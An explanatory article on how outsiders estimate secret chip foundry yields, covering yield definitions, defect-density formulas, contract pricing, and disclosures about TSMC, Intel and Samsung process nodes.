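# Estimating secret foundry yields from outside the fab

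## What is yield, and why do foundries keep it secret?

In chipmaking, yield is the share of the chips on a silicon wafer that pass a stated test. It largely determines what a chip costs to make and how many chips a factory can deliver. Foundries, which make chips designed by other companies or by another division of their own company, measure yield constantly but rarely publish it. Investors, journalists and governments therefore try to estimate it from outside, using evidence that varies widely in quality.

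### Wafers, dies and defects

A wafer is a thin disc of silicon, usually 300 mm across. The factory builds many copies of the same circuit side by side on the wafer over hundreds of steps, then saws it into rectangles called dies. A die in a package with connections to the outside is the chip that a customer buys. A process node is a generation of the manufacturing technology, such as Samsung 3 nm or Intel 18A. The name is a label, not a measured length.

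A very small flaw can ruin a chip, such as a particle that lands between two wires and joins them, or a contact hole that an etching step leaves closed. Many flaws land on empty parts of the die and do no harm, so engineers count only the ones that kill a chip. The average number of these per square centimetre of wafer is the defect density, written D0. One such defect is enough to fail a die. A larger die is more likely to contain one, and fewer large dies fit on a wafer, so the number of working chips falls quickly as die area grows, as *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End Co-Design of Neural Network Processors* (2026) notes in its account of chip fabrication.

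### Four meanings of the word

When the wafer is finished, test machines touch fine probes to each die and run electrical patterns through it. Different people use different criteria for a pass.

Functional yield is the share of dies whose circuits work, at any speed. Parametric yield is the share of those working dies that also meet the limits for speed and power. Sellable yield is the share of all dies that the company can sell in some form, including dies with a faulty part switched off. Suppose a wafer holds 100 dies, 70 work, and 56 of those meet the speed and power limits. Functional yield is 70% and parametric yield is 80%. If the company also sells 9 of the slower dies as a cheaper model, and 10 of the 30 failed dies after disabling one bad processor core in each, sellable yield is 75%, which is higher than the functional yield.

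Line yield is the share of wafers that get through the factory without being scrapped. A worked example in *Integrated Circuit Costs*, teaching notes from the Milwaukee School of Engineering (MSOE), uses a line yield of 95%, which raises the effective cost of a $2,000 wafer to $2,105. Further losses come after the wafer is cut into dies, during packaging and final test. *Chiplet Actuary* (2022), a cost model for chips, calculates the overall yield of a conventional single-die product by multiplying wafer yield (its name for line yield), die yield, packaging yield and test yield. With a line yield of 95%, a die yield of 74%, a packaging yield of 98% and no loss at final test, the overall yield is 69%.

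Commercial breakdowns of this kind hardly ever reach the public, but research laboratories sometimes publish theirs. *Characterisation of the first wafer-scale prototype for the ALICE ITS3 upgrade* (2025) describes a large silicon sensor for a particle detector at CERN, the European physics laboratory. For every wafer, the paper sorts sensor regions into those that failed when powered, those that worked but missed the performance criteria, those that failed because of the readout architecture, and those that worked fully. Excluding powering failures and a group of problems the designers had anticipated, the region yield in functional tests exceeds 98%. Powering failures were more common on odd-numbered wafers than even-numbered ones, which the physicists attribute to slight differences in how the two groups were processed. Yield therefore varied between wafers of the same design made on the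 same process, so a figure from a few wafers may not describe the rest.

### The two formulas

Two formulas connect defect density with yield. The simpler one is the Poisson model:

Y = exp(−A × D0)

Y is the functional yield as a fraction between 0 and 1, A is the area of the die in square centimetres, and D0 is the defect density per square centimetre. The term exp means the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power in the brackets. *Statistical Yield Modeling for IC Manufacture* derives the formula from a chip of n components, each with the same small probability p of being faulty. The number of faults follows a binomial distribution. When n is very large and p very small, a Poisson distribution with an average of A × D0 faults per die approximates it well. The formula gives the probability that a die has no faults.

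The weak point is the assumption that defects fall independently, like scattered rain. In practice they cluster. A scratch or a burst of particles ruins several neighbouring dies and spares the others, and a die with five fatal defects is no more lost than a die with one. For the same average density, then, clustering leaves more dies untouched. *Statistical Yield Modeling for IC Manufacture* calls the Poisson formula "badly pessimistic" for large chips for this reason. The remedy is to let the expected number of faults itself vary from die to die, and the usual way of doing so leads to the negative binomial model:

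Y = (1 + A × D0/α)^(−α)

Here α (alpha) is the clustering parameter, which has no units. A small α means strong clustering. As α grows, the formula approaches the Poisson one, and according to the same paper, clustering is effectively absent once α exceeds 4 or 5. Recent cost models, including the one in *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* (2026), which covers chips with spare parts, use the negative binomial formula because it captures clustering.

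The MSOE notes use the example of Apple's A5 processor, a 122 mm² (1.22 cm²) die on a Samsung 45 nm process, with D0 at 0.25 and α at 10. These are classroom values that Samsung did not publish. A × D0 is 0.305, so the Poisson formula gives a yield of exp(−0.305), or 73.7%. The negative binomial gives 1.0305 to the power of −10, or 74.0%. With stronger clustering, at α = 2, it gives 75.3%. The choice of formula makes little difference on a die this small, but on a 6 cm² die with the same defect density, Poisson gives 22% and the negative binomial with α = 2 gives 33%.

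Outsiders often use the formulas in reverse to calculate defect density from a reported yield. Under Poisson, D0 = −ln(Y)/A, where ln is the natural logarithm. Under the negative binomial, D0 = (α/A) × (Y^(−1/α) − 1), which requires a value of α that outsiders seldom have. A yield of 74% on the A5 die would imply a D0 of 0.25 under Poisson and 0.27 under the negative binomial with α = 2.

Both formulas account only for random defects. They leave out dies that work but run too slowly, as well as systematic failures, in which a layout feature fails in the same place on die after die because the process cannot make it reliably. An analyst who puts a parametric or sellable yield into the formula will therefore get a different D0 from the foundry's.

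### Who knows the figure

The foundry knows its yields because it runs the tests or receives the results, and its customers know the yields of their own chips. For example, the processor designer AMD had a supply contract with GlobalFoundries, the manufacturing business it had spun off. *Wafer Supply Agreement Amendment No. 1* (2011) provides for monthly reports on shipments, payments and yield performance. AMD had to file the document with the US securities regulator, but the public copy replaces the sensitive terms with asterisks, including the words that would show on what basis AMD was paying.

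Some suppliers also see a good deal of yield data. PDF Solutions, a Californian company, sells yield-analysis software to foundries and chip designers. It also designs test chips, which are run through a customer's factory to measure the process and are not sold. The company acknowledges in its *2025 Annual Report* that its services may involve collecting customers' product, process and test information, most of which the customers regard as competitively sensitive. It warns investors that customers worried about disclosure to competitors may ask it to stay away from key products or processes. Three customers brought in 53% of its revenue in 2025, so it has a strong reason to be discreet. It names KLA, Onto Innovation and Synopsys as competitors in yield-management systems, and their staff presumably see comparable data.

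Governments can ask chipmakers for confidential information, and can sometimes make funding conditional on an answer. In November 2021 Samsung and the memory maker SK Hynix answered a US survey of the chip supply chain. Kim, writing for the Korean newspaper Asia Economy, reported that they handed over the minimum and left out sensitive customer information. In March 2023 the US Department of Commerce required companies seeking subsidies under the CHIPS and Science Act, the American programme to pay for new chip factories, to submit financial projections and the calculations behind them. Asia Economy's *Even the Profit Calculation Excel File is Different?* singled out the expected yield of particular facilities as something firms might consider a business secret. Tom's Hardware's *Korean Chipmakers Say CHIPS Act Requirements Unacceptable* likewise reported that Korean companies saw a threat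 to their trade secrets.

The government keeps the data it obtains out of public view. NIST, the US standards institute, which houses the subsidy programme, told applicants that the federal freedom-of-information law already exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. It also told them that the programme office might share their data with other parts of the government, since the Act requires the Commerce Department to coordinate with the Defense Department and the Director of National Intelligence, among others. A few officials may therefore have read unpublished yield figures. But an expected yield in a subsidy application is a forecast made by a company with a financial interest in the figure.

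Nearly everyone else is guessing: shareholders, reporters, rival foundries, and most of the analysts whose numbers the press repeats.

### Why it stays secret

The most obvious reason foundries keep yield secret is that it would reveal their costs. Anyone who knows roughly what a wafer costs to process and how many dies fit on it can estimate what each good chip costs the foundry once they know the yield.

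That knowledge would help customers negotiate prices. According to *Samsung raises foundry chip prices up to 15% amid AI demand* (2026), Samsung raised the price of its 4 nm process in July 2026 by 10% to 15% for customers in China and the United States, but by only 5% to 10% for those in Taiwan, home of TSMC, the largest foundry. By industry estimates, Samsung's foundry business had lost money since 2022. A supplier that charges customers different amounts would not want any of them to know its margin. Even the price increases were commercially sensitive enough that the article's two sources insisted on anonymity.

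Yield is also the closest thing to a public grade for a foundry's engineering. In December 2026, Amazon and Google were reportedly considering Samsung as a manufacturer because TSMC was short of 2 nm capacity. In *TSMC's 2nm Bottleneck Opens Door for Samsung, but Yield Is Key*, Lee (2026) wrote that Samsung's opportunity depended on its yield. A foundry in that position will show its numbers to a serious customer under a confidentiality agreement. It gains little by publishing them, because customers would push for lower prices if the yield were good and hold back orders if it were poor.

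### Who pays for the bad dies

The contract determines whether a poor yield hurts the foundry or the customer. Under wafer pricing, the customer pays a fixed price for each wafer, regardless of how many dies work. If the yield halves, the customer's cost per working die doubles, while the foundry's revenue per wafer stays the same. Under good-die pricing, the customer pays only for dies that pass testing, and the foundry bears the cost of the rest.

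AMD and GlobalFoundries used both kinds of pricing in 2011. That April, AMD announced that it would pay fixed prices for 45 nm wafers, while its price for products on the newer 32 nm process would "be based on good die". Goodhead (2011), in *AMD and GlobalFoundries renegotiate 32nm deal*, took the switch to mean that AMD had been getting too many bad dies from each 32 nm wafer. That inference is reasonable, because a buyer content with its yields has little reason to change the terms, but it doesn't give a yield figure. The contract also shows that GlobalFoundries did not take on all the risk. AMD agreed to pay a further $430 million over 2012 in four equal instalments, provided GlobalFoundries was by then producing the chips commercially. AMD would owe the money even if yields fell below an agreed "Target Yield Curve", and it would owe less if GlobalFoundries earned a bonus for good yields.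 The old pricing was to return from January 2012.

A later case shows how hard it is to establish even whether a customer pays per wafer or per good die. In 2023 Brett Simpson, an analyst at Arete Research, reported that Apple was paying TSMC only for good dies on its new 3 nm process, instead of about $17,000 a wafer, and would return to normal wafer prices once yields reached 70%. PhoneArena's *Apple paying TSMC special rate for 3nm A17 Bionic, M3 production* repeated this, along with a current yield of 55%, which it explained as a bit less than half of the wafers going to waste. This confuses dies with wafers. A die yield of 55% means that 45 of every 100 dies on a typical wafer are bad, and hardly any wafer is a total loss. MacRumors' *TSMC Not Charging Apple for Defective 3nm Chips* (2023) carried a similar story that August. Ming-Chi Kuo, an analyst who follows Apple's suppliers, denied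 it, saying, as Wccftech reported, that TSMC does not absorb the loss on defective wafers and that its customers buy either finished goods or wafers.

The two accounts may be closer than they sound. If Apple bought finished chips, the price of each could already include the expected waste, so Apple would still be paying for bad dies indirectly. The difference between the accounts would matter if the yield turned out worse than expected when the price was set, and neither account settles who would have paid then. Apple's arrangement also can't be generalised to other customers. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, describes TSMC as giving its clients quite different terms, from volume discounts to earlier access to new technology.

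The type of contract probably also affects who leaks yield figures. A customer on wafer pricing loses money on every bad die, and a rumour of poor yields may help it win a discount or excuse a late product. Under good-die pricing, the customer worries mainly about short supply, while the foundry bears the loss and would prefer to keep it from investors and future customers. Someone who receives a leaked figure seldom knows which type of contract applies.

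### What outsiders have to go on

Foundry engineers present papers at technical conferences, often with results from test chips that consist mostly of memory. Laboratories do teardowns, in which they buy a finished product, take it apart and measure the die inside to get A for the formulas. The range of products that a company sells from one die design, some slower and some with parts switched off, is a clue to how many dies fall short of the full specification. Company accounts record profit margins and write-downs, the charges a firm takes when its inventory or equipment is worth less than its books state. People also talk to reporters, or to analysts who make supply-chain checks by privately questioning suppliers, customers and staff.

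## What does a quoted yield percentage mean?

A yield percentage describes one particular die, and the same process can produce very different percentages on dies of different sizes. At a defect density of 0.4 per cm², about what Intel disclosed for its 18A process in September 2024, the Poisson formula gives a yield of 93% for an 18 mm² die, 67% for a 100 mm² die and 4% for an 800 mm² die. The two larger sizes are close to those of real chips. Tom's Hardware's *Gelsinger fires back at recent stories about 18A's poor yields* lists Apple's A18 Pro phone processor at 105 mm² and each of the two main dies in Nvidia's Blackwell AI processors at about 800 mm². The newest lithography machines can print at most 858 mm² in one exposure.

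The table below adds the negative binomial results with α = 3. Its last two columns give the defect density that each formula implies for a 50% yield.

| Die area | Yield at D0 = 0.4 (Poisson) | Yield at D0 = 0.4 (negative binomial, α = 3) | D0 implied by 50% (Poisson) | D0 implied by 50% (negative binomial, α = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 mm² | 93% | 93% | 3.85 | 4.33 |
| 100 mm² | 67% | 69% | 0.69 | 0.78 |
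| 800 mm² | 4% | 11% | 0.087 | 0.097 |

For comparison, TechSpot's *Intel's troubled 18A chip process finally running smoothly* gives 0.1 to 0.2 as the usual range for a mature node. A 50% yield on the smallest die therefore means the process is in serious trouble. On the 100 mm² die, the same yield suggests the process is still some way from maturity, and on the 800 mm² die it would be excellent.

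Under the Poisson model, the yield of a new die size is the known yield raised to the power of the new area divided by the old. A yield of 50% on a 100 mm² die becomes 0.5 to the power of 8 on an 800 mm² die, or 0.4%. The negative binomial with α = 3 gives 3.4%, almost nine times as much. The two formulas nearly agree when scaling down, where 50% on the 800 mm² die implies 92% or 91% on the 100 mm² one. Scaling down from a large die is therefore fairly safe, while scaling up magnifies any error in the formula. In his Berkeley lecture notes, *Yield Modeling and Analysis*, Leachman (2014) recommends Poisson only for dies of up to about 25 mm² or for cases with less than one expected defect per die.

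The choice of formula also explains some of the conflicting yields that journalists derived from Intel's figure of 0.4 defects per cm². For a die of 858 mm², *The Intel 18A's 10% efficiency bullshit* relayed estimates from 3.23%, the Poisson result, to 22.56%, the negative binomial result with α = 1. HotHardware's *Former Intel CEO Pat Gelsinger Sets The Record Straight* quoted 8% from the analyst Ian Cutress for a die of the same size, and Tom's Hardware calculated about 9% for 800 mm². Both match a third formula, the Murphy model, which averages the Poisson yield over a range of defect densities. The spread could be wider still, since GlobalSino's *Electron microscopy* gives 0.3 to 5 as the practical range of α. For the 800 mm² die at the same defect density, that range gives yields from 48% down to 8%.

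### What counts as a pass

In November 2026 Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, gave a yield of 70% for 18A. 凤凰网's *英特尔CEO确认：Intel 18A良品率已提升至70%* (2026) pointed out that he didn't specify the test, and added that the industry would normally take such a figure as functional yield. IEEE's overview *Integrated circuit yield*, however, defines yield as the share of dies that meet all electrical and functional specifications. On the wafer described earlier, 70 of the 100 dies work and 56 of those are fast enough, so the functional yield is 70% but the yield under IEEE's definition is 56%. Four months before Tan spoke, TechNews' *AMD 也下單？* (2026) attributed an estimate of 85% for 18A to the bank KeyBanc. The two figures may use different definitions, so the difference between them is not evidence that yields fell.

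Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare define parametric yield as the percentage of chips that meet performance specifications, which leaves unclear whether the total includes chips that do not work. If 70 of 100 chips work and 56 meet the specifications, parametric yield is 80% of working chips or 56% of all chips.

Repair can raise the number of good dies considerably. Designers often add spare blocks of memory to a chip, and the factory can swap these in for faulty ones after the first test. *Redundancy Yield Model for SRAMs*, which deals with the fast memory built into processors, expresses the gain as a multiplier M, the number of good dies after repair divided by the number before. If 60% of the dies pass at first and M is 1.4, the yield after repair is 84%. For a 1 cm² die, the Poisson model gives a D0 of 0.51 from the yield before repair and 0.17 from the yield after, although the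 wafers are the same. Yields before and after repair are especially easy to confuse for foundries' test chips, which are mostly memory.

Switching off faulty units does something similar for large processors. Suppose identical cores fill 80% of an 800 mm² die and D0 is 0.2. Under the Poisson model, 20% of the dies have no defects. If the company can also sell dies with one defective core disabled, the sellable share rises to about 46%. An outsider who mistook the 46% for functional yield would calculate a D0 of 0.10, half the true value. Tom's Hardware notes that Nvidia and Broadcom build a lot of redundancy into their AI chips, so the few percent that a yield calculator returns for a very large die is a poor guide to how many the company can sell.

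Dies near the rim of the wafer, where processing varies most, are another source of disagreement. According to the IEEE overview, foundries typically leave these dies out of the calculation, which can raise the quoted yield considerably. Leachman reports a survey of five chipmakers in 2002 and 2003, in which one 75 mm² product yielded 57% over the whole wafer. That was 85% of the average yield in the middle, which was therefore about 67%.

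A reporter may also confuse the yield of bare dies with the yield of finished products, which includes packaging losses. HotHardware's *Intel's Alleged 18A Chip Manufacturing Struggles* suggests that this happened in a Reuters story about Panther Lake, an Intel laptop processor that combines several dies in one package. This guess is reasonable because each joining step can spoil good dies.

### Which wafers, and when

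Intel's finance chief, David Zinsner, told an investor conference in March 2026 that some 18A wafers were yielding far less than others. Tom's Hardware's *Intel CEO embraces its 18A node for external customers* (2026) noted that he did not specify whether he meant functional or parametric yield. When wafers vary this much, the best one shows what the process can achieve, while the average determines how many chips the company can ship and at what cost. In Leachman's example of a factory's wafer-by-wafer results, a long tail of bad wafers pulls the average yield below that of the typical wafer.

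Yields also change quickly while a process is young. 鲍's *三星电子2纳米良率接近60%，剑指台积电力争科技巨头订单* relays figures from the Korean outlet ChosunBiz for SF2, the first version of Samsung's 2 nm process. They put the yield at about 30% in mid-2025, in the fifties in January 2026, about 55% in August and nearly 60% in late September. An article that repeats a six-month-old figure may mislead readers about the current yield, even if the figure was accurate at the time. Older processes also took years to improve. In Leachman's survey, with yields adjusted to a 50 mm² die, the first company to reach 50% at the 250 nm node did so 22 months after the first product wafer, and no company reached 80% until month 61.

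A new version of a node also changes the calculation. Samsung's second version, SF2P, is supposed to make chips 8% smaller. At the same defect density, that shrink would raise a 60% yield to 62.5% under the Poisson model. But defect density may change, because engineers still have to debug the new version's process changes.

Early yield figures often come from trial production, where conditions differ from those in a volume factory. Intel began making Panther Lake dies in small numbers at a development site in Oregon while it prepared a factory in Arizona for volume production, so for a time "the 18A yield" could have referred to either site. The design may also be provisional. According to *Brief Intel 18A Yield Note*, by the pseudonymous investor Irrational Analysis, Broadcom's 18A test chips relied on version 0.7 of the process design kit, the files designers use to predict how the transistors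 will behave. If an early kit is wrong, a chip can miss its speed target even if the factory makes it as designed.

A quoted rate of improvement needs as much care as a quoted yield. TrendForce's *Intel 18A Yields Up 7%–8% Monthly as 2H26 Customers Expected* (2026) reported Tan's statement in May 2026 that 18A yields were improving by 7% to 8% a month. Suppose the starting yield was 50% and the rate was 7.5%. If Tan meant percentage points, the yield after six months would be 95%. If he meant that each month's yield was 1.075 times the previous month's, it would be 77%. If he meant that the share of bad dies shrank by 7.5% a month, which is how Leachman measures progress, it would be 69%.

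### Questions to ask of any quoted figure

- Which die is it, how large is it, and is it a product or a test chip?
- What did a die have to do to pass: work at all, meet the speed and power limits, or be good enough to sell in some form?
- What is the total: every die on the wafer, only those away from the rim, or only those that had passed an earlier test?
- Did the count come before or after memory repair, and before or after packaging?
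- Does it cover the best wafer, a selected batch or all production?
- When did the factory finish those wafers, as opposed to when the article appeared?
- Which version of the node was it, at which factory, and in trial or high-volume production?
- If the figure is a rate of improvement, is it in percentage points, or a percentage of something else?

Few published figures come with answers to more than two or three of these questions. The report of nearly 60% for Samsung gives the version and an approximate date. The die might be the Exynos 2600, the phone processor that was the first SF2 product, but the report doesn't give the die's area or the test used. If the figure is a functional yield, the Poisson model gives a D0 of 0.51 for a 100 mm² die and 0.34 for a 150 mm² one. If it is instead the share of all dies that work and meet the speed limits, and 80% of working dies meet those limits,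 functional yield is 75% and D0 for the 100 mm² die is 0.29. The report gives no reason to prefer any of these readings.

### Is defect density a better measure?

In December 2024, just after leaving his post as Intel's chief executive, Pat Gelsinger wrote that anyone who judged a process by a percentage without defining the die size did not understand yield. "Yields are represented as defect densities," he added in the post, which *Former Intel CEO Gelsinger Addresses 18A Chip Yield Controversy* reproduces. He was right about die size, as the table above shows. Engineers use D0 because, as Leachman explains, it allows a fair comparison between factories that make dies of different areas.

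But D0 values are comparable only if they were calculated in the same way. An outsider who starts from a yield of 50% on an 800 mm² die gets a D0 of 0.087 with the Poisson model and 0.125 with the negative binomial model at α = 1. *Chiplet Actuary* notes that the extra parameter in one widely used equation can be read as either the degree of clustering or the number of critical layers, which are the layers that are hardest to make. Leachman gives a version of the second reading in which D0 is the defect density for each layer. Ten critical layers at 0.04 each produce the same yield as a total of 0.4 with α = 10, so a foundry that quoted the per-layer figure would appear to have a tenth of the defect density.

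Yield also depends on layout, because a particle is more likely to cause a fault in a crowded design. *CATCH* (2025), a cost model for products assembled from several dies, therefore multiplies the die's area by the share of it in which a defect would cause a fault. If two 800 mm² designs are made on a process that leaves 0.4 particles per cm², and the vulnerable share is 50% in one and 80% in the other, their Poisson yields are 20% and 8%. The defect densities calculated from those yields and the full die area would be 0.20 and 0.32 per cm², even though the factory is equally clean in both cases.

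Failures that do not come from random defects cause larger errors. In eight of the eleven products Leachman lists, these systematic losses exceeded the random ones. The list includes two products that one company made at 250 nm, a 75 mm² die with a yield of 57% and an 11 mm² die with a yield of 84%. The Poisson formula converts these yields to defect densities of 0.75 and 1.60, which would suggest that the small die came from a much dirtier factory. After Leachman separated out the systematic losses, including those at the wafer's edge, the densities were 0.27 and 0.29. These corrected densities fit Gelsinger's claim well, but the correction required maps of which dies had failed on each wafer, which outsiders do not have.

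Comparisons over time are also hard to interpret. In August 2026 Zinsner said that defect density on 14A, the node after 18A, was falling faster than on any Intel process since 22 nm. Defect density can fall quickly and still be high if it started at a high level. Tom's Hardware's *Intel 14A defect density is dropping faster than the company expected* cautioned that inspection equipment has changed in the intervening 16 years, so Intel may no longer count the same things as defects. TrendForce's *Intel CFO Says 14A Defect Reduction Fastest Since 22nm* (2026) reports the Chinese outlet ijiwei's view that the decline is a leading indicator and that the real tests begin with trial production, which Intel plans for the second half of 2027.

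Finally, D0 normally leaves out parametric failures. Irrational Analysis, who invests in chip companies, made this point against people who cited Intel's 0.4 as proof that a rumoured 18A yield of 10% was impossible. On a 100 mm² die, 0.4 defects per cm² gives a functional yield of 67%. If, hypothetically, only 15% of those working dies met the specification, the overall yield would be 10%, and both the 0.4 and the 10% would be correct. Putting that 10% into the Poisson formula would give a defect density of 2.3 per cm², almost six times the one Intel disclosed.

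## What do foundries disclose at conferences?

Foundries release most of their yield data at technical conferences and at their own symposiums for customers and partners. TSMC holds a symposium in California each spring and repeats it elsewhere, including in Hsinchu, Taiwan. At these events it shows charts of defect density falling over time for the new process node and earlier ones, often without numbers on the vertical axis. At technical conferences, engineers present papers to their peers. The three most important are the International Electron Devices Meeting (IEDM), on transistors and manufacturing processes, the International Solid-State Circuits Conference (ISSCC), on circuit design, and the VLSI Symposium, which covers both. A paper on a new node may give the yield of a memory test chip. Executives also give similar figures to investors, and TSMC's most recent number came from an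 earnings call.

The memory is SRAM, the fast kind built into processors. It suits foundries because it repeats one small cell millions of times, and a tester can check each cell separately and locate any fault. TSMC has used a 256-megabit (Mb) SRAM on successive nodes.

### The 5 nm test chip

In December 2019 TSMC presented a paper at IEDM on its 5 nm process, N5, which was then in trial production. TSMC reported an average yield of about 80% for a test chip, and more than 90% for the best wafers, but left out the chip's size. Cutress (2019) worked out the size in *Early TSMC 5nm Test Chip Yields 80%, HVM Coming in H1 2020*, an article for the hardware site AnandTech. TSMC had disclosed that the chip held 256 Mb of SRAM, that each memory cell covered 21,000 square nanometres, and that SRAM made up 30% of the chip's area. Multiplying the first two figures gives 5.376 mm² of memory, and dividing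 by 0.3 gives 17.92 mm² for the whole chip.

Cutress then entered that area in an online yield calculator and adjusted the defect density until the yield was 80%. The result was 1.271 defects per cm², with 2,602 good dies out of 3,252 on the wafer. At the same density, a 100 mm² die, roughly the size of a phone processor, would yield 32.0%. Both the density and the 32.0% yield match the Murphy model. The Poisson formula gives 1.245 defects per cm² and a 29% yield for the 100 mm² die, and the negative binomial with α = 2 gives 1.32 and 36%.

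The chip area used affects the estimate more than the choice of yield formula. The paper described two test chips, one containing only SRAM, and did not make clear which had yielded 80%. Cutress at first assumed it was the SRAM chip, whose area of 5.376 mm² gave a defect density of 4.26 per cm² and a yield of 5.4% for a 100 mm² die. After rereading the paper, he used the larger chip instead, but David Schor of the chip-reference site WikiChip told him that even the resulting 32% was a little low for trial production.

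Cutress may also have underestimated the chip's size. His 5.376 mm² counts only the memory cells, but a real memory block also contains wiring and control circuits. Jones (2025), in *IEDM 2025*, an analysis for the research firm TechInsights, calculates that the cells fill only 67.5% of the memory area on TSMC's 7 nm process. Lammers, who covered the 2024 conference for Semiconductor Digest, gives a density of 32 Mb per mm² for N5, so 256 Mb would take up 8.0 mm². If TSMC's 30% referred to whole memory blocks, the chip was about 26.7 mm². The Poisson formula then gives 0.84 defects per cm² and a 43% yield for the 100 mm² die, which would fit Schor's remark better.

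None of these figures covers speed. As Cutress pointed out, a chip might have passed just by turning on. The paper did include plots of the voltages and frequencies at which its processor circuits ran, from 1.5 GHz at 0.7 volts to 3.25 GHz at 1.2 volts. The plots show what at least one chip could do, but not how many others could match it. Cutress gave "Headlines" as the reason foundries usually quote a yield without the die size, in reply to a reader's question below the article.

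### Getting numbers out of a chart

By August 2020, N5 was in high-volume production, and TSMC reported on its progress at that year's symposium. Cutress (2020), in *‘Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm’*, describes two charts. The first, on a logarithmic scale, showed that N5 had a lower defect density than the 7 nm process, N7, at the same point in development. He read a defect density of 0.10 to 0.11 per cm² for N5 from the second, which had a linear scale. TSMC expected that figure to fall below 0.10 in the following quarter. At that density, a 100 mm² die yields about 90%.

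If the figures are taken at face value, defect density fell twelvefold in eight months. Much of that drop is probably real, since factories learn quickly at this stage and, as Draper (2020) noted in *TSMC Unveils Details of 5nm CMOS Production Technology Platform*, the IEDM paper had reported a declining defect density. But engineers submit conference papers months ahead, so the wafers behind the 80% were made before December. If the test chip was larger than Cutress thought, the starting defect density was also lower. TSMC may also have calculated its curve from different chips, with different rules for what counts as a defect. Even so, anyone who had used the 32% to forecast the supply of N5 phone processors for late 2020 would have been much too pessimistic.

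When a chart's axis has no numbers, an analyst needs a point whose value the company has published elsewhere. Cutress reports that TSMC gave N7's defect density as 0.09 per cm² three quarters after high-volume production began. To estimate the new node's defect density, the analyst measures the heights of that point and the new node's latest point in pixels, then multiplies 0.09 by the ratio of the second height to the first.

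Suppose the N7 point is 30 pixels above the bottom of the chart and the new node's point is 90 pixels above it. If the axis is linear and starts at zero, the new node has three times N7's defect density, or 0.27. If it starts at 0.05 instead, the new node's defect density is 0.17. If the axis is logarithmic and 100 pixels represent a factor of ten, it is 0.36. Two anchors are enough to calibrate an axis of known type, but checking whether the axis is linear or logarithmic requires a third, which few charts have.

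Reading the horizontal axis also requires an assumption, because TSMC aligns its nodes by the number of quarters before or after mass production starts, and it decides when that is. Defect density falls steeply around that date, so shifting one node's line by a single quarter can change which node looks better.

Jones checked one such reading against TSMC's own announcements. At IEDM in December 2024, TSMC displayed a chart of power efficiency by node with no units. Jones copied the image into Excel, set the bar for the 28 nm node to 1, and adjusted the other values until his bars matched TSMC's. He then built a second set of bars from the improvements TSMC had announced for each node. The two sets agreed down to 10 nm. From 7 nm onwards, TSMC's bars rose faster than the announced improvements implied, and the chart showed a 55% gain from 3 nm to 2 nm, against an announced 30%. Different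 definitions may explain some of this gap, because using 30% less power for the same work is a 43% gain in work per unit of energy, but that is still less than 55%. The chart is missing from the final version of the paper, and Jones suspects the mismatch is the reason. Defect-density charts can less often be checked this way, because foundries seldom announce how much defect density fell from one node to the next.

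Measuring pixels also requires the original image. In April 2025 TSMC showed a chart comparing the defect density of its 2 nm process, N2, then two quarters from mass production, with that of N3, N5 and N7. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density* reported that N2 was lower than all three at the same stage, but gave no value. The same article describes N2 as starting above N5 and then closely following N3. Both descriptions can be right only if the N2 line dropped below the others within about a quarter. Measuring the article's illustration can't settle this because, according to its caption, it was redrawn with DALL-E and ChatGPT. The German site ComputerBase had published the original slide.

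### N2 and A14

N2 is TSMC's first process with nanosheet transistors, in which the gate that switches the current surrounds the channel on all sides. The new transistor design made customers nervous about yield, and TSMC released more figures for N2 during development than it has since production began.

Some of the disclosed yields are averages and others are best results. AnandTech's *TSMC performance and yields of 2nm on track* reported that N2's 256 Mb SRAM had passed 80% "depending on the batch", while the average was about 70% in March 2024, up from about 35% in April 2023. *TSMC confirms significant yield and performance improvements in A14 update* (Shilov, 2026) gives higher numbers for the same process, over 50% in April 2023 and over 80% in April 2024. The 80% figure evidently describes the best batches, and the 50% figure probably does too.

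The December 2024 paper has the same problem. Jones took an average yield above 80% and a peak above 90% from it. The abstract on the *Logic* page of TSMC's research site gives only "~>90%". According to Lammers, Geoffrey Yeap, who led the N2 team, told the IEDM audience that test chips had reached "95 percent peak yields with no repair".

| Date | Node | Yield with 256 Mb SRAM | Kind of figure | Source |
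|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | N2 | about 35% | average | AnandTech |
| April 2023 | N2 | over 50% | not stated | Shilov |
| March 2024 | N2 | about 70% | average | AnandTech |
| April 2024 | N2 | over 80% | some batches | AnandTech |
| December 2024 | N2 | over 80% | average | Jones |
| December 2024 | N2 | 95% | peak | Lammers |
| April 2026 | A14 | over 80% | not stated | Shilov |
| July 2026 | A14 | close to 90% | not stated | TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) |

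A series like this is good for measuring progress. If the test chip stays the same, its area cancels out, and the Poisson formula gives the relative change in defect density from the yields alone. When N2's average yield rose from 35% to 70%, the expected number of fatal faults per chip fell from 1.05 to 0.36, a drop of two-thirds in eleven months.

The level of defect density is much harder to recover because it is unclear what area the yield applies to, the same problem that first misled Cutress in 2019. Jones describes the yield as that of an SRAM array, while Lammers describes test chips that also contained a graphics processor and high-speed input and output circuits. At N2's density of 38.1 Mb per mm², 256 Mb of SRAM takes up 6.7 mm². If the average yield of 80% applied only to the SRAM, defect density was 3.3 per cm² and a 100 mm² die would have yielded 4%. If it applied to a whole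 chip with SRAM on 30% of its area, as in the 5 nm case, the chip was 22 mm², defect density was 1.0 per cm² and a 100 mm² die would have yielded 37%. Jones took the yields as a sign of excellent defect densities, which fits the second result far better than the first.

In 2026, with N2 in production, TSMC mostly described its yield in words. Its annual report for 2025 mentions "excellent progress" in yield, and its press release for the April 2026 symposium refers to "strong yield performance" on 2 nm. Borecraft's blog post *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one* (2026) relays a claim that N2's yield has improved faster than N3's did. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands*, reported one hard number from the Hsinchu session on 14 May, a yield above 98% for CoWoS, TSMC's packaging method that mounts several dies on a shared base. Design & Reuse's *TSMC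 Highlights 2nm and Advanced Packaging Progress* specifies that this was for the version with a base 5.5 times the largest area a lithography machine can print at once. The 98% is not the yield of the chips themselves, which TSMC did not give.

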